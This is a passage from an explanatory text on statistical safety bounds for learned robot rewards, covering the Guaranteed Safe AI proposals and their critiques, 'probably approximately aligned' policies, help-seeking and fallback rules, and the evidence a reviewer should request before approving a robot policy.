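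This certificate also covers average performance within a task. Schnitzer and colleagues consider that appropriate for a warehouse robot, whose long-run throughput matters more than an occasional mistake. Where a single failure is unacceptable, as in medical decisions, they recommend a guarantee for the next episode. This guarantee can use only one run per sampled task, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence about new tasks.

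Direct evidence about rare accidents accumulates slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's failure rate is below one per million miles, it would have to drive three million miles without a failure, in conditions like those of its later use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of safe driving would show that the rate is probably below this level, but a vehicle with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure.

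### Wider proposals for guarantees

"Guaranteed safe AI", as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, combines a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Either the world model or the specification can be a probability distribution, so a reward posterior could in principle serve as part of a specification.

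Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that learned rewards are ready for this role, because behaviour is ambiguous, many methods are sensitive to assumptions about people, and learned reward models are hard to interpret. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing left to optimise. "Fall on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips" meets this requirement, but an unlimited return does not.

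"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. It places probabilistic inference that becomes correct only with unlimited computation at level 6, and it requires level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. A bound from a Markov chain whose distance from the posterior is unknown would therefore not count as a strong guarantee, even if the reward model were right.

A proof about the system can't remove errors in the world model. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that the system is safe within the model guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

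Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* doubts that such proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in bridges and buildings. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the programme against Dickson's article and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson's comparison suggests asking whether a reward model can be checked against measurements. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks and compare the result with their model, but nobody can measure a person's true reward so directly.

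Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, apply a similar guarantee to decisions that affect a whole society. They combine people's reported satisfaction into a single reward. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any state, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that such a policy exists if the KL divergence between the true and the modelled transition probabilities is, for every state and action, below

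ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted welfare. With γ = 0.9 and ε equal to 10% of ΔW, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate would have to be within 0.025 percentage points. Measuring one probability that precisely takes about 15 million observations, and a society offers no such supply of repeated trials.

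Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that these policies require a lot of computation and are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions. They propose the more modest step of blocking any action of an existing policy that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could no longer achieve a required level of welfare. The less accurate the world model is, the more actions this filter blocks, until the system can't act at all. The filter also only keeps a good future possible, without ensuring that the system will choose the actions that lead there.

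### Should anyone rely on the bound?

Without a bound, someone has to decide whether a policy is good enough, usually by watching it. Trinh and colleagues argue that people find it hard to judge from a policy or a learned reward whether a robot will do what they want. With a bound, the robot can decide to ask for help before it makes a mistake. In simulations with noise added to the demonstrations, their robots stopped asking for help too early less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The people in their user study made mistakes less often than that, which is encouraging, although real mistakes may be less random than simulated ones.

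The bound also allows a fallback rule, in which the robot uses its learned policy only when the bound on that policy's loss relative to a trusted baseline is low enough, and otherwise uses the baseline. With Long as the baseline and δ = 0.05, the bound on Short's loss is 6, so a robot with a limit of 5 would take Long and ask about red cells. The robot must also be able to switch to the baseline safely when it is in doubt, so stopping would not be a suitable baseline for a robot halfway through lifting a patient.

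Other people can also inspect the assumptions behind the bound. A reviewer who disagrees with the prior, the features or β can change them and recompute it. With a single learned reward, the reviewer may not notice that such choices were necessary.

The main danger is false assurance. For the overconfident person on the slippery floor, the bound was zero and the true regret was 34. Someone who saw only "99% confidence" would have trusted this robot more than one with no bound. Brown, Niekum and Petrik warn that the danger remains even with BROIL, which optimises for the worst part of the posterior.

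The published tests provide little evidence about high-stakes use. Brown and Niekum, Bajgar and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues tested their bounds in simulations and one small user study, and none of their papers reports a safety-critical deployment that relied on its bound.

These arguments favour using the bound mainly as a reason to hold a policy back. One plausible reward under which the policy does badly is enough to justify caution, but approval is justified only if no important reward has been left out, which analysts often can't establish from the demonstrations.

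### Evidence a reviewer should request

A reviewer needs evidence about the robot and its users as well as the calculation:

| Evidence to request | Reason to withhold approval |
|---|---|
| The unit of reward, the cost of each kind of accident, and whose priorities the reward represents | Patients or bystanders bear costs that the reward leaves out |
| The bound from each starting state, and the regret under each severe reward | The average is low only because the bad cases are rare |
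| The bound under other reasonable priors, values of β and transition probabilities | A small change pushes the bound above the limit |
| The number of effectively independent rewards, drawn after the developer fixed the policy | The sample is too small for the stated risk level |
| Results for people with assigned rewards, with severe rewards reported separately | Too few people took part to support the stated percentage |
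| Accident counts for the final policy in its intended setting, since answers to test questions may not match actions | The robot has made too few trips to rule out the relevant accident rate |
| Tests of the fallback and of the signal that triggers it | The fallback is unsafe, or the robot can't reach it in the middle of a task |

If the robot completes 299 trips without a fall, we can be 95% confident only that it falls on at most about 1% of trips. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a fall. A simulator can run that many trips quickly, but the result then depends on how accurately it models falls.

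In the robot floor example, a reviewer could approve Long for an owner who can't say how bad red cells are. Short has the better average, but its 95% bound changes sharply if the probability of r = 20 is 6% instead of 5%, and the reviewer can't find out which probability is right by drawing more rewards.
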